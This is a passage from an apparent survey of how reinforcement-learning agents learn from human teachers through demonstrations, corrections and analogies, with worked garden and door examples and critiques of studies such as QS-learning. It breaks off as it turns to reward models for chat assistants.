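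Srivastava, Frazier and colleagues got a different result in *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents on Human Satisfaction*, when teachers could see only part of the maze. They tested 24 people in a maze without hazards and 30 in one where stepping into water ended the attempt. This time, the agent that followed only 60% of commands had the worst ratings, and the delayed agent caused the least frustration in the maze with water.

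Srivastava and colleagues suggest that a short delay gives teachers time to decide when they don't know what lies ahead. Two changes to the delayed agent may also have helped. The agent didn't move while it waited, so the command still applied to the place where the teacher had given it, and the agent then obeyed for one step instead of five. But it took much longer to train in the maze with water than in the one without.

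## Demonstrations and corrections treated as examples of good action

An agent that receives the command "right" one square too late associates it with the wrong square. Guiding the agent along the path avoids this problem because the recording pairs each action with the state in which the teacher took it. The teacher also doesn't have to describe the route in words.

A designer can have the agent either copy the owner's recorded actions or work out what reward would make those actions worth taking.

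### Copying the route or inferring the reward

Copying, which roboticists call *behavioural cloning*, is ordinary supervised learning, as Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics*, explain. The agent treats each recorded state as a question and the teacher's action as the answer. It adjusts its policy π to make the teacher's actions as probable as possible:

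maximise Σ log π(a | s) over all recorded pairs (s, a).

If the owner went forward from a tile three times and sideways once, the policy that best copies the owner goes forward from that tile 75% of the time. The formula contains no reward, so the agent learns nothing about what the actions were for.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from the actions and looks for a reward that would make them sensible. A common version assumes that the teacher tends to choose actions with high values. If R is a possible reward function and Q_R(s, a) is the action value under it, the teacher takes action a with probability

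P(a | s, R) = exp(Q_R(s, a) / λ) / Σ exp(Q_R(s, a′) / λ),

where the sum runs over every action a′ available in that state. With λ near zero the teacher almost always takes the best action, and with a large λ the teacher acts almost at random. The agent multiplies these probabilities along the recorded route and updates its beliefs about the reward:

P(R | route) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

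In the three-by-three garden from earlier, the path runs up the left side and along the top, past the flowers, to the house. The owner leads the dog along it once. The reward for reaching the house is 10, and the discount factor is 0.9. The agent considers three possible rewards for stepping on a flower tile and initially treats them as equally likely. It assumes the owner always makes the best move, choosing at random when several are equally good.

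| Reward for a flower tile | Probability of the owner's exact route | Agent's belief afterwards | Value of a detour over two flower tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 1/9 | 7.3 |
| −1 | 1 | 4/9 | 5.6 |
| −6 | 1 | 4/9 | −3.0 |

If there were no penalty for flowers, the path would be one of several equally good routes, because the owner had two equally good moves at the gate and two more on the next tile. Any penalty makes the path the only best route. The owner's walk is therefore evidence that flowers matter, but it fits a penalty of 1 exactly as well as a penalty of 6.

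The difference matters once someone leaves a wheelbarrow on the last tile of the path. The copier walks to the corner, turns right and bumps into the wheelbarrow, because it has only one recorded action for the corner. The shortest way round goes back one tile and then crosses two flower tiles. An agent takes this detour if it believes the penalty is small and stays on the path if it believes the penalty is large. An agent that averages over its beliefs expects a penalty of about 3.1 per flower tile, so it values the detour at about +2.0. It crosses the flowers, although it assigns probability 4/9 to a reward under which it should have stayed off them.

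An agent that copies its teacher's actions can also fail because its own mistakes take it to states a competent teacher doesn't visit. Complete demonstrations don't cover these states, so the agent has no recorded action to copy there. If it has a 1% chance of straying on each move, it has only a 37% chance of making a hundred moves without straying. An agent that has inferred a reward can still work out how to get back, but it needs much more computation because it has to find the best actions under every reward it considers.

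### Showing is different from doing

Both methods usually assume that the teacher is simply doing the task well. But someone who cooks a chicken for dinner behaves differently from someone who is teaching a novice to cook one, and who may make a point of washing their hands where the novice can see it. This example comes from Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*. They model a teacher who chooses a route according to what an observer would infer from it:

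P_show(route | R) ∝ P(R | route)^α

The number α sets how strongly the teacher prefers informative routes. Choosing informative examples also matters in teaching more generally. For example, the numbers 2, 2 and 2 are all even, but 2, 18 and 202 are much better for teaching someone what "even" means.

Suppose the flowers in the garden are harmless. An owner who only wants to reach the house takes the path a quarter of the time. An observer who sees the owner take the path assigns a probability of only 1/9 to the flowers being harmless, whereas seeing any of the other five shortest routes would make the observer certain. With α at 1 and only the six shortest routes to choose from, an owner who wants to teach therefore takes the path about 2% of the time.

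Ho and colleagues tested whether people do this. In the first experiment, 59 people moved around a grid with three possible goals, all knowing where the reward was. One group earned a bonus for reaching it. The other group earned a bonus that depended on how well a partner did after watching their moves. Reaching the goal was enough to show the partner where the reward was, but people in the second group still chose clearer routes. For instance, if moving right could also have led to a different goal, they tended to go up first. For two of the goals, they took the clearer route in an average of 1.82 out of three rounds, compared with 1.05 for the first group.

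In the second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid of coloured tiles to a goal worth ten points. Orange, purple and blue tiles were each either safe or carried a two-point penalty, and each person did all eight possible combinations. People who were only doing the task took efficient routes. Those who knew that a partner would watch, and then cross a different grid, wandered over several safe colours and stepped back and forth between them. On average, they returned to an already visited tile 1.38 times, against 0.10 times in the other group. Both groups earned about the same number of points, since extra steps on safe tiles carried no penalty. Teachers might take fewer detours in a task where each step takes effort.

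An agent that copies the teacher's actions would learn these detours as part of the task. If the teacher steps from orange to purple, back to orange and then on towards the goal, the agent learns two actions for the orange tile and will sometimes return to purple needlessly. Inverse reinforcement learning benefits from the detours. A standard algorithm that did not account for teaching recovered the true rewards better from the teaching routes than from the efficient ones.

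### Expecting to be taught

An observer who knows that a demonstration is meant to teach could in principle learn more from it. To measure how much more, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020, *Communication in Action*) showed the 464 routes from the coloured grid to new participants, who judged whether each colour was safe. Only some of them knew that the demonstrator was trying to communicate.

Observers judged more accurately mainly because of the routes the teachers took, and only slightly because they knew the demonstrator's intention. Teaching routes multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by about 1.5, while knowing the intention multiplied them by about 1.14. For an observer who would otherwise be right 80% of the time, a teaching route raises this to about 86%, and knowing the intention raises it to about 82%.

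A program may gain nothing from assuming that a person is teaching it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) describes a robot that is allowed on pavement and has to learn whether it is also allowed on grass. Someone who is just crossing the park walks on the grass half the time if it is allowed, and never if it is forbidden. When this person takes the pavement, a robot that assumes they are just crossing lowers the probability that grass is allowed from 1/2 to 1/3. A robot that assumes they are teaching lowers it to zero, because a teacher would have walked on the grass if it were allowed. If the person was only crossing the park, grass may still be allowed, and the second robot has wrongly ruled that out.

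Milli and Dragan prove that, when person and robot share the same goal, a robot that wrongly expects teaching does no better than one that fails to notice it. The proof assumes that the robot's model of people is otherwise right, so they also tested both robots on the demonstrations from the coloured grid. The robot that expected teaching did worse than the literal one even when people were trying to teach, but the difference was not statistically significant.

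One reason is that people vary. Only 70% of the people asked to teach fitted the model of a teacher better than the model of someone doing the task. But when Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the robot that expected teaching still got 90% of the rewards right, so this variation can't explain the whole result. For now, it seems better to ask people to teach and have the program interpret their routes as ordinary behaviour.

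### Different bodies and different views

A person and a robot rarely make the same moves, because a gripper applies force differently from a hand and a camera records a scene differently from an eye. The *correspondence problem* is the problem of finding a mapping between the teacher's states and actions and the learner's. The textbook *Robot Learning from Human Teachers* (Chernova and Thomaz, 2014) discusses it at length.

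The simplest solution is to have the teacher operate the robot, either by steering it with a joystick or by moving its arm by hand, while the robot records its own joint positions. The robot can therefore make every recorded motion, and a teacher who moves the arm by hand can feel its limits. Moving the robot by hand is difficult with a humanoid that has dozens of joints, and impossible if the teacher isn't in the same room or can't safely touch the robot.

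Teachers can also do the task with their own bodies while cameras or a sensor suit track them. This is often more natural, but a program has to translate human movements into robot movements, and any mistake in the translation ends up in the examples the robot learns from. Some systems avoid the problem by ignoring actions. For one outdoor robot, people drew routes on a map, and the robot's planner worked out how to drive them.

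Even a perfect copy of the teacher's movements leaves out what the teacher saw. Suppose the owner goes forward on dry days and steps sideways round a puddle on wet ones. The dog's state includes only which tile it is on, so its recordings show two different actions for the same state. If half the days are wet, a learner that copies the owner steps sideways half the time, whatever the weather. A learner that infers what the owner wants concludes that the owner doesn't mind which way it goes. Chernova and Thomaz describe projects that prevented this problem by having teachers drive the robot while seeing only its camera feed.

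*Show or Tell?* found that, in a cooperative teaching game, differences between what the teacher and learner perceived hindered teaching by language more than teaching by demonstration. However, demonstrations were less likely than language to convey nuanced information.

### What a recording leaves out

A recording contains the action the teacher took, but not the ones the teacher considered and rejected. Copying ignores these rejected actions, while inverse reinforcement learning assumes the teacher weighed every action available in the state, because the sum in its formula covers all of them. If the owner walks the long way round to the house because they have never noticed a gap in the hedge that leads straight there, the agent treats the longer route as evidence that the owner dislikes the gap.

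A recording also doesn't show which details the teacher meant to teach. When someone moves a robot's arm to pick up a cup, the robot records the angle of every joint, the speed, any pauses and the cup's position. If the cup then moves ten centimetres, a robot that copies the joint angles exactly will miss it. Several demonstrations with the cup in different places may look unrelated as joint angles but nearly identical once the designer describes the gripper's position relative to the cup. The designer chooses which description to use, and the teacher may never know about that choice. Joint angles would be the right choice for teaching a wave or a dance step.

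More demonstrations can help with both problems, but they are expensive. A correction supplies some of the missing information directly.

### Stepping in part-way

In a correction, a person watches the robot work, stops it when something goes wrong and moves it the way it should go. This shows the agent an alternative that demonstrations leave out, the motion the robot had planned and the person rejected. The correction also starts from a state the robot reached by itself, so it covers the situations an agent gets into when it copies demonstrations imperfectly. The corrected motion may not be ideal. Someone who grabs a robot's arm just before it knocks over a vase is trying to save the vase, and may move the arm clumsily.

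People also choose when to step in, and most earlier methods ignored this. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used recordings of 120 people who each watched a robot arm make 64 attempts to put blocks into matching coloured holes. The arm sometimes headed for the wrong hole or aimed slightly off, and people could take hold of it at any time to correct it. They believed the arm was learning from them and that its successes would raise their pay, but it was following a script. The recordings contain 3,585 corrections.

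The researchers first trained a network to predict when a person would step in, given the arm's planned motion and the true goal. They then used it in reverse to find which goal would best explain the moment a person actually chose:

P(goal | moment, planned motion) ∝ P(moment | goal, planned motion)

Suppose someone stops the arm early as it moves towards the red hole. If people stop it this early six times as often when the block belongs in the blue hole as when it belongs in the red one, the timing gives odds of 6 to 1 for blue. Where the person grips the arm and which way they first push it is separate, spatial evidence. Wang and colleagues combined the two kinds of evidence by raising the timing probability to the power 0.8 and the spatial probability to the power 0.2. If the first push favours red by 2 to 1, the combined odds are still about 3.7 to 1 for blue.

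At the start of a correction, combining timing and position identified the goal better than either alone, but only when the analysis left out corrections in the last tenth of the planned motion. With those included, the combination did worse than position alone. Many people waited until the arm was almost at the hole, when their grip was already enough to identify the goal. Timing added nothing once the person had let go, because people usually released the arm very close to the right hole. The moment of a correction is therefore useful mainly to a robot designed to start helping before the person has finished. The researchers chose the weight of 0.8 because it worked best on these recordings, so the results probably overstate the combination's accuracy slightly.

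When people correct a robot also depends on what they think of it. In earlier work with the same arm, the group found that people stepped in sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when the robot seemed more competent. A robot that treats every early correction as a sign that its goal is badly wrong would misinterpret these people's corrections.

### Turning a correction into comparisons

In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) took 876 of these corrections, all from the first 90% of the planned motion, and turned each into a set of comparisons. For the motion after the person stepped in, they matched the corrected path with the planned one at 30 points and assumed that the corrected path was better at each. For the motion before that, they assumed that every moment was slightly worse than the previous one, as if the person's approval had gradually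 fallen until they reached for the arm. They also tried a version in which approval first rises and then falls.

The researchers trained a network to give the better member of each pair a higher score. They then tested whether these scores could identify the goal and predict how soon the person would step in. The goal error is the distance between the network's estimates and the true location.

| Comparisons used for training | Error for the goal | Error for the time of the correction |
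|---|---|---|
| After: corrected path better at each of 30 points | 0.07 | 1.18 s |
| After: corrected path better as a whole | 0.70 | 1.12 s |
| Before: steadily getting worse | 0.16 | 0.94 s |
| Before: getting better, then worse | 0.24 | 1.11 s |

How people moved the arm best predicted where the block should go, while the build-up to the correction best predicted when they would step in. The build-up alone also did well at identifying the goal. Using both sources gave the lowest average error for the goal, but it was not significantly better than the best version of either source alone. This fits the earlier finding that timing adds little about the goal once the robot has seen the whole correction.

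The scores worked about as well for people whose corrections the network had never seen, so they probably reflect something people have in common. But all the scores come from one block-placing task, and the network had the true goals during training. No robot has yet used such scores to change its behaviour, so it is too early to say whether they would reduce the number of corrections people must make.

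### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

A correction shows which motion the person rejected, but it can leave the reason unclear. Someone who drags a robot's arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the cup next to the laptop and from the edge of the table. The path gets longer and the arm's posture changes. A learner can attribute the correction to any of these changes and pick the wrong one.

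*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) proposes that people correct a robot by moving objects in the scene, such as a laptop, instead of changing the robot's motion. The robot repeats the same motion while the person rearranges the scene until that motion is acceptable. Speed, posture and path length stay the same, so they can't be the reason for the edit.

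The FERRET system learns a score for how undesirable each situation is. It assumes that this score falls as the person drags the arm or the object from a bad position to a good one. One version describes each situation by the gripper's position relative to every object. Moving a laptop left then looks the same as moving the gripper right, so the system can learn from either. Two other versions use a network that learns the relations between objects itself.

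Ngui and colleagues compared these three versions with an earlier method, using different numbers of examples and five training runs for each number. When the robot only had to avoid a laptop, all four methods eventually learned this from movements of the arm. When a harmless cup stood next to the laptop, none of the methods could learn from arm movements that the laptop was the problem, and all of them marked the area around both objects as bad. When the laptop was moved away in the examples and the cup stayed in place, the version with relative positions learned to avoid roughly the right area. The two network versions avoided too large an area, and the earlier method did not learn that the laptop was the problem.

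In a third test, the robot had to keep away from the laptop only when carrying an open cup. The examples were arm movements with an open cup and an equal number with a closed cup, the latter marking every position as equally acceptable. The earlier method couldn't represent the difference between the cups and avoided the laptop in both cases. The network versions made almost no errors with the closed cup. For the robot to learn this, the teacher also had to show when the rule doesn't apply, which a person correcting a mistake has little reason to do.

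The researchers made all the examples themselves, so the tests don't show whether ordinary people would think of moving the laptop, or would move only the laptop. An edit can also be ambiguous. Someone who slides the laptop away from the arm may also move it away from the cup, and a robot that can represent relations between objects might learn to keep laptops and cups apart.

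## Analogies treated as associations between states

Demonstrations and corrections teach an agent only about the situations in which the teacher gave them. For example, a dog that has learned to go in through the front door knows nothing about the back door until it tries it or its owner explains that the back door is like the front one.

An analogy of this kind is a state association, which lets the dog apply what it learned at the front door to the back door. But the owner has not said how the doors are alike. Both might lead into the house, or both might just be green. The owner also has not said how far the likeness goes, so the dog could treat the two doors as the same or take the comparison as a first guess and check it.

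### Sharing an error

Rosenfeld, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging human knowledge in tabular reinforcement learning*, express how far a likeness goes as a number. Their algorithm, QS-learning, adds a similarity function σ to Q-learning. For any two pairs of state and action, σ gives a value from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same). After each step, the agent computes the usual Q-learning error δ, the new estimate minus the old one, for what it has just done. It then applies this error to every similar pair (s̃, ã), scaled by the similarity:

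Q(s̃, ã) ← Q(s̃, ã) + α σ(s, a, s̃, ã) δ

Suppose going into the house earns a reward of 10, every value starts at zero, the learning rate α is 0.5, and the owner's analogy gives the two doors a similarity of 0.6. When the dog goes in at the front, the error is 10, so the value of going in at the front rises to 5. The value of going in at the back rises by 0.5 × 0.6 × 10 = 3, although the dog has never used that door. If the dog goes in at the front again on the next walk, the error is 5, and the values become 7.5 and 4.5.

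If the dog only ever uses the front door, that door's value approaches 10 and the back door's approaches 6. When the dog first tries the back door, it finds an error of 4 and raises the back door's value to 8. It also applies 0.6 of that correction to the front door, raising its value from 10 to 11.2. Later visits to the front door lower it again.

An older rule handles the second door differently. Ribeiro, Pegoraro and Reali Costa (2002), in *Experience Generalization for Concurrent Reinforcement Learners*, have the agent pretend that the same experience happened in the similar state, and compare the result with that state's own value:

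Q(s̃, ã) ← Q(s̃, ã) + α σ(s, a, s̃, ã) [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s̃, ã) ]

Under this rule, the back door's value climbs to 10 while the dog uses only the front. A similarity of 0.6 slows the climb but doesn't limit how high it goes. The dog learns about the back door at six tenths of the speed, whereas under the other rule six tenths of the value carries over. An owner who says the doors are fairly alike has probably not considered which of these she means.

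### Nearby, mirrored or with the same effect

Somebody has to write the similarity function. Rosenfeld and colleagues found three kinds again and again in the code that people wrote for them.

Similarity of *representation* links states whose descriptions nearly match. In a simple soccer game with two simulated players on a grid, a programmer can treat two states as similar if they differ only in that one player stands a square further down. Ribeiro and colleagues built such a function by hand. They reasoned that when the learner has the ball, the opponent's exact position makes little difference. They multiplied the similarity by 0.7 for each move the opponent would need to get from its position in one state to its position in the other, so states one move apart have a similarity of 0.7 and states two moves apart have a similarity of 0.49.

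*Symmetry* links mirror images and rotations. If the learner discovers that moving up is good in the lower half of the pitch, it can conclude that moving down is good in the upper half. The analogy has to transform the action along with the state. When a symmetry is exact, merging the matching pairs leaves the best policy unchanged, but people often have to assume that it is exact. In the game Pursuit, where two predators chase a prey, rotating the whole scene by 90 degrees changes nothing if the prey flees in all directions alike, but the predators don't know whether it does.

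Similarity of *transition* links actions that have the same effect. When the video-game character Mario stands beside a gap, walking right and running right both end in a fall.

These kinds of similarity can conflict. In the garden, the middle of the path is next to the flower bed, so similarity of representation would link the two tiles closely, even though the owner wants the dog to treat them as opposites.

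### What 51 programmers wrote

Rosenfeld and colleagues studied whether people other than a method's inventors could use it. The 51 participants, 48 computer science students and three programmers experienced in reinforcement learning, wrote code that returned a similarity for any two state-action pairs the agent might meet. Writing this code is much harder than telling a machine that two doors are alike, and it requires skills that most teachers don't have.

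In the first experiment, 16 graduate students each built two agents for the soccer game, which has about 41,000 state-action pairs. They built the agents a week apart and had at most 45 minutes for each. They wrote a similarity function for one agent and a *state abstraction* for the other. A state abstraction groups states together so that the agent keeps one set of values for each group.

Another 32 students worked on harder games and also wrote shaping rewards, which give the agent extra reward for promising moves. Half of them worked on Pursuit, which has about 46 million pairs. The researchers later combined each student's shaping reward with that student's similarity function. The table gives the average results. In Pursuit, the score is the number of turns needed to catch the prey, so lower is better.

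| What the programmer added | Soccer: games won in training | Soccer: games won afterwards | Pursuit: turns in training | Pursuit: turns afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain learning) | 60.8% | 72.5% | 144.0 | 36.1 |
| Groups of states | 42.7% | 47.7% | 131.7 | 54.9 |
| Similarity function | 68.2% | 74.5% | 110.1 | 33.0 |
| Shaping reward | – | – | 44.7 | 25.5 |
| Shaping reward and similarity function | – | – | 37.3 | 28.6 |

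In soccer, all 16 students did better with their similarity function than with their groups of states. Similarity mostly helped the agent learn sooner, since its lead over plain learning shrank to two percentage points by the end. The comparison with plain learning is slightly uncertain because both of each student's agents came with a ready-made potential-based shaping reward, and Rosenfeld and colleagues don't report whether the plain learner had one too.

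Four of the 16 similarity functions hurt performance. The agents that used them won 56.9% of their games in training and 61.5% afterwards. Half of the students linked nearby positions and seven used mirror images. The two best agents combined both ideas. Two students tried similarity of transition, for example by treating every defensive move towards the opponent as alike wherever the players stood, but neither version helped by itself.

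In Pursuit, similarity functions again beat plain learning for most students, but shaping rewards did far better than either. Of the 16 students, 14 wrote much the same simple reward, which encouraged predators to move towards the prey and discouraged every other move. Adding a similarity function made these agents learn somewhat faster but perform slightly worse after training. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore overstate their results when they conclude that the combination is consistently superior.

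They also conclude that shaping rewards came most naturally to programmers. The Pursuit students' ratings fit this, at least when rewards are compared with similarities. On a scale where 10 meant simple, the students rated writing similarities 5.6, writing rewards 7.5 and grouping states 8.1. They reported the most mental effort and time pressure when writing similarities, and thought more time would have helped them most with that task.

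The other 16 students, who had to improve a Mario player, gave the opposite ratings, finding similarity the easiest method and the most appropriate for the game. But 13 of their 16 similarity functions made the player worse, as did 10 of the state groupings and 11 of the shaping rewards. The students' feeling that analogies suited the game was a poor guide to whether their own analogies would help. However, 45 minutes was probably too short for any method, because Mario has more than 100 billion pairs and a single test took up to half a minute.

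The three experts each worked on one game, with no time limit. In soccer, the agent with a shaping reward outperformed the one with similarities for about the first 900 games and then fell behind it, while the agent with both led from the start. The Pursuit expert also got the best results from combining the two, but only after removing the rotations, which had begun to hurt performance. In Mario, adding similarities to the shaping reward made almost no difference. The Mario expert said that his shaping rewards got worse the longer he worked on them, whereas adding more similarities kept helping. With only one expert per game, it is impossible to tell how much of these results is due to the expert and how much to the game.

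Using similarity also takes more computing, because each experience changes many values. The soccer expert's similarity agent took about 40 seconds to play 2,000 games, while the plain agent took 4.5. Analogies look like a useful second step for someone who can already describe good behaviour in a reward.

### When the analogy is false

State groupings did badly in soccer even though people wrote them with the same knowledge of the game. One likely reason is that a grouping is an analogy with the similarity fixed at 1, and the agent cannot discover when the grouping is wrong.

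Suppose an agent visits two states, A and B, equally often. Going sideways earns a reward of 1 in A and −1 in B, while going forward earns 0.2 in both. Either action ends the task, and the agent keeps trying both. The teacher mistakenly says that going sideways in A is like going sideways in B.

With a similarity of 1, every visit changes both estimates by the same amount. Visits to A raise them and visits to B lower them, so with a small learning rate they settle near 0. Going forward, at 0.2, then looks better in both states. This is the right choice in B, but the agent loses 0.8 on each visit to A. If the agent visited A three times as often as B, the estimates would settle near 0.5. The agent would then go sideways in both states and lose 1.2 on each visit to B.

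With a similarity of 0.5, QS-learning gets both states right in the end. Write e(A) and e(B) for the average errors that remain in the two estimates. The estimates stop changing only when

e(A) + 0.5 e(B) = 0 and e(B) + 0.5 e(A) = 0,

and both equations hold only if both errors are zero. The false analogy costs time but not correctness. The agent needs twice as long to learn the difference between A and B as it would without the analogy, and at a similarity of 0.9 it needs ten times as long. A true analogy between two pairs can at most double the speed of learning. A teacher who isn't sure of a comparison therefore has good reason to choose a number well below 1.

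Rosenfeld and colleagues claim more generally that QS-learning converges to the best policy with any fixed similarity function, but the example with a similarity of 1 contradicts this. Similarities below 1 can also prevent this convergence. For example, we can add a state C where going sideways earns 1, as it does in A. The teacher gives B a similarity of 0.9 to both A and C but doesn't compare A with C, so the program sets the similarity between A and C to 0.

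Starting from estimates of zero, visits to A and C raise B's estimate by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for every 1 that visits to B lower it. B's estimate therefore rises, although going sideways is bad there, and its growing error then lowers the estimates for A and C. With a learning rate of 0.1, after a hundred visits to each state, all three estimates have the wrong sign, are more than ten units from zero, and continue to grow. In a chain of three states like this one, the estimates diverge whenever the similarity between neighbours exceeds about 0.71. Giving A and C a similarity of 0.81, which is 0.9 × 0.9, would prevent this, so the teacher's failure to compare A and C did as much damage as the false comparisons.

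The claim seems to rest on a proof for a different rule. Rosenfeld and colleagues cite work by Szepesvári with two different co-authors, including *A Unified Analysis of Value-Function-Based Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Szepesvári and Littman, 1999), which covers Q-learning with updates to several states at once. *Static and Dynamic Aspects of Optimal Sequential Decision Making* (Szepesvári, 1998) analyses such updates for the older rule, where each state's error depends on its own value. With a fixed similarity and suitable sampling of the states, that rule converges, but to values that blend each state with similar states, and these can differ from the true values.

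The table compares the two rules for states A and B. The true value of going sideways in A is 1, and the agent chooses correctly there only if its estimate is above 0.2.

| Similarity of A and B | QS-learning: final estimate for A | QS-learning: time needed, compared with no analogy | Older rule: final estimate for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | the same | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 times as long | 0.33 |
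| 0.9 | 1 | 10 times as long | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | never gets there | 0 |

Under the older rule, the agent acts wrongly in A permanently once the similarity exceeds two thirds. QS-learning tolerates a much stronger false analogy between two states, but it can diverge when there are three.

Szepesvari also bounds the error that a grouping can cause under the older rule. If the true values within each group differ by no more than d, the final values are wrong by at most d / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and d = 0.1, the error is at most 1. A good similarity function therefore links states with nearly equal values. But Szepesvari points out that nobody knows those values in advance, so a teacher who offers an analogy is in effect guessing that they are close.

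The safest repair is to reduce the analogy's influence over time. Ribeiro and colleagues prove, for a version of the older rule in two-player games, that the agent reaches the same values as it would without any analogy if the similarity shrinks to zero at least as quickly as the learning rate. The analogy then speeds up early learning, and the agent's own experience determines the final values.

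### Letting reward pick out the likeness

A similarity score measures how alike two situations are, but the agent also needs to know in what respect they are alike. A chess player who sees a knight attack a king and a rook at once may remember a game in which a queen did the same. The two boards may have no piece on the same square, so comparing them square by square would miss the likeness.

Foster and Jones (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Analogical Similarity to Guide Schema Induction and Attention*, compare the structure of two situations by searching for the best way to pair the objects and relations in one with those in the other. In the chess example, their method pairs each attack with an attack and scores the match higher if the knight is then paired with the queen, the king with the king, and the rook with the rook.

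The agent estimates the value of a new position by averaging the values of positions it remembers, weighted by how well each one matches. If a remembered position with a value of +1 has three times the weight of another with a value of −1, the estimate is 0.5. If the new position turns out to be worth 1, the agent raises both remembered values, the closer match by three times as much as the other. It also gives the +1 position more weight in future, because that position's value was closer to the correct value than the average was.

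When comparing two positions reduces the agent's prediction error by an unusually large amount, the agent stores what they have in common as a new, more abstract example. The agent thus uses rewards to select which shared structures to remember. Without this filter, it could collect many patterns that recur in chess but are irrelevant to who wins.

Foster and Jones tested the idea in noughts and crosses, with 64 copies of each of five versions of the agent. Each copy played 50,000 training games against itself and was regularly tested against a perfect player. The version that compared boards square by square learned extremely slowly. Allowing rotations and reflections helped. Storing the structure that boards had in common brought further improvement when comparing them had reduced the prediction error, but not when the boards were chosen at random. Learning how much weight to give each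 example also helped. One of the most useful patterns had the opponent's marks in the centre and one corner, with the opposite corner free. Others contained irrelevant details, such as a stray nought beside a winning row.

This shows that an agent can use reward to pick out useful similarities, but in a game where the researchers had told it which squares form a line and which eight rotations and reflections to try. In a richer task, the agent would have to search for a mapping to everything it remembers. No teacher took part, though a person who said "think of that game with the queen" could save the agent most of that search.

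A structural analogy can also translate the action. The lesson from the first board is to capture with the knight, which should become a capture with the queen on the second board. An agent that knew only that the boards were similar would look for a knight to move. Foster and Jones's noughts-and-crosses player didn't need to translate actions because it learned the values of positions after its move, and they leave that translation to a later version.

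### Do the same to the radish

People also use analogies to set goals. A cook who has watched someone dice a carrot can dice a radish without seeing a picture of a diced radish. Hansen-Estruch, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent that can be given goals this way. It receives images of the start and end of an example task and must make the corresponding change in its own environment.

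The agent converts each image into a list of numbers, and training arranges these so that subtracting the numbers for the earlier image from those for the later one gives the change. Suppose two numbers are enough, one for the angle of a drawer and one for how far it is open. In the example, the drawer goes from (30, 10) to (30, 0), a change of (0, −10). If the agent's own drawer is at (75, 10), adding the change gives (75, 0), which is that drawer closed at the same angle. The real system uses 256 numbers, and no one assigns their meanings in advance.

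Two tasks count as alike during training if the agent's policy would earn similar rewards in both at each step. This definition settles in advance which similarities matter, so drawer colour is ignored because it doesn't affect reward. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues prove that two tasks never differ in value by more than their distance on this measure, so tasks that are close have similar values, as Szepesvari wanted.

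In a simulation with two drawers and a button, the agent succeeded in 44% of attempts when given an image of the exact goal and in 40% when given only an analogous example. The next best method for analogous examples did better with the exact goal, at 52%, but its success rate fell by nearly half, to 28%, with an analogous example.

The measure compares rewards step by step, so it rates closing an almost shut drawer and closing a wide-open one as rather different tasks, which a person would find odd. The agent learned its associations from 50,000 recorded steps, and no person told it that any two tasks were alike.

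### Asking people what matters

A teacher can point out the respect in which two states are alike. In Sophie's Kitchen, the teacher pointed at a bowl to tell the robot what to use next. In *Toward Supervised Reinforcement Learning with Partial States for Social HRI*, Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues propose that a teacher point at the reasons for an action. Their robot plays a game about food chains with a child on a touchscreen, while an adult supervises from a tablet. Before the robot moves the eagle to the rat, it highlights both animals to show which parts of the situation it has considered. The adult can let the move go ahead (a reward of +1), cancel it (−1) or change the highlighting.

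The robot stores each judgement with only the features the adult highlighted. To compare these with a new situation, it subtracts the average squared difference from 1. Suppose four numbers describe each situation, the old one was (1, 0.2, 0, 0.5), and the adult highlighted the middle two by tapping them on a screen. If the new situation is (0, 0.3, 0.1, 1), the similarity on the highlighted features is 1 − (0.01 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.99. On all four it would be only 0.68. The robot multiplies the similarity by the stored reward and chooses the action with the highest result.

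The formula can favour a judgement with one highlighted feature over a more careful one with five, because a single feature often matches many situations almost perfectly. Senft and colleagues proposed the method before testing it with children, and they name its main difficulties. The adult may rely on something that the robot's description leaves out. In this game the description contains the animals' energy and the distances between them, so an adult who cancels a move because the child looks bored has nothing to highlight. Highlighting two animals can also mean different things to different people, such as how close the animals are or how hungry they are.

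Many people find it easier to recognise a likeness than to name the features behind it. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) therefore show people three robot motions and ask which two are most similar. For example, a dog might walk quickly along a garden path, slowly along the path, or quickly through the flowers. An owner who pairs the two walks on the path shows that flowers matter more to her than speed. The system uses many such answers to learn a representation that places motions close together if people see them as alike.

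The questions are not about which motion is better. Bobu and colleagues use the finished representation to learn reward functions for different people and tasks, so an owner who wants the dog off the flowers and one who likes seeing it roll in them could share it. Each answer is still ambiguous, because the two path walks may also have been equally long or equally muddy.

An owner can be more direct in ordinary language, by saying that the back door is like the front one because both lead into the house, or that rain makes no difference. These sentences identify which features matter and which don't, information the bare analogy lacked. But the program has to connect the words to its own description of the world, and, as with the robot and the bored child, that description may lack the relevant feature. If the dog's state doesn't record where a door leads, the program can't use the owner's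 explanation to compare doors.

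## Remarks in ordinary language used to train language models

The state of the *language model* inside a chat assistant is more likely than the dog's to include the feature an explanation refers to, because that state is text. The model takes in the conversation so far and gives a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the probabilities are the policy.

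A language model can process a user's remark as written. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia in one word and gets the answer "The capital of Australia is Canberra." The user replies, "Right idea, but I asked for one word." With this reply, the user praises the content, criticises the length, gives the reason and makes clear what the answer should have been. A designer can reduce the remark to a score or a comparison between two answers and train on that, or keep the words and have the model infer what they imply about its answer.

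### Reducing a remark to a number

Chat assistants usually learn from comparisons. People see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to give every answer a score r that predicts these choices:

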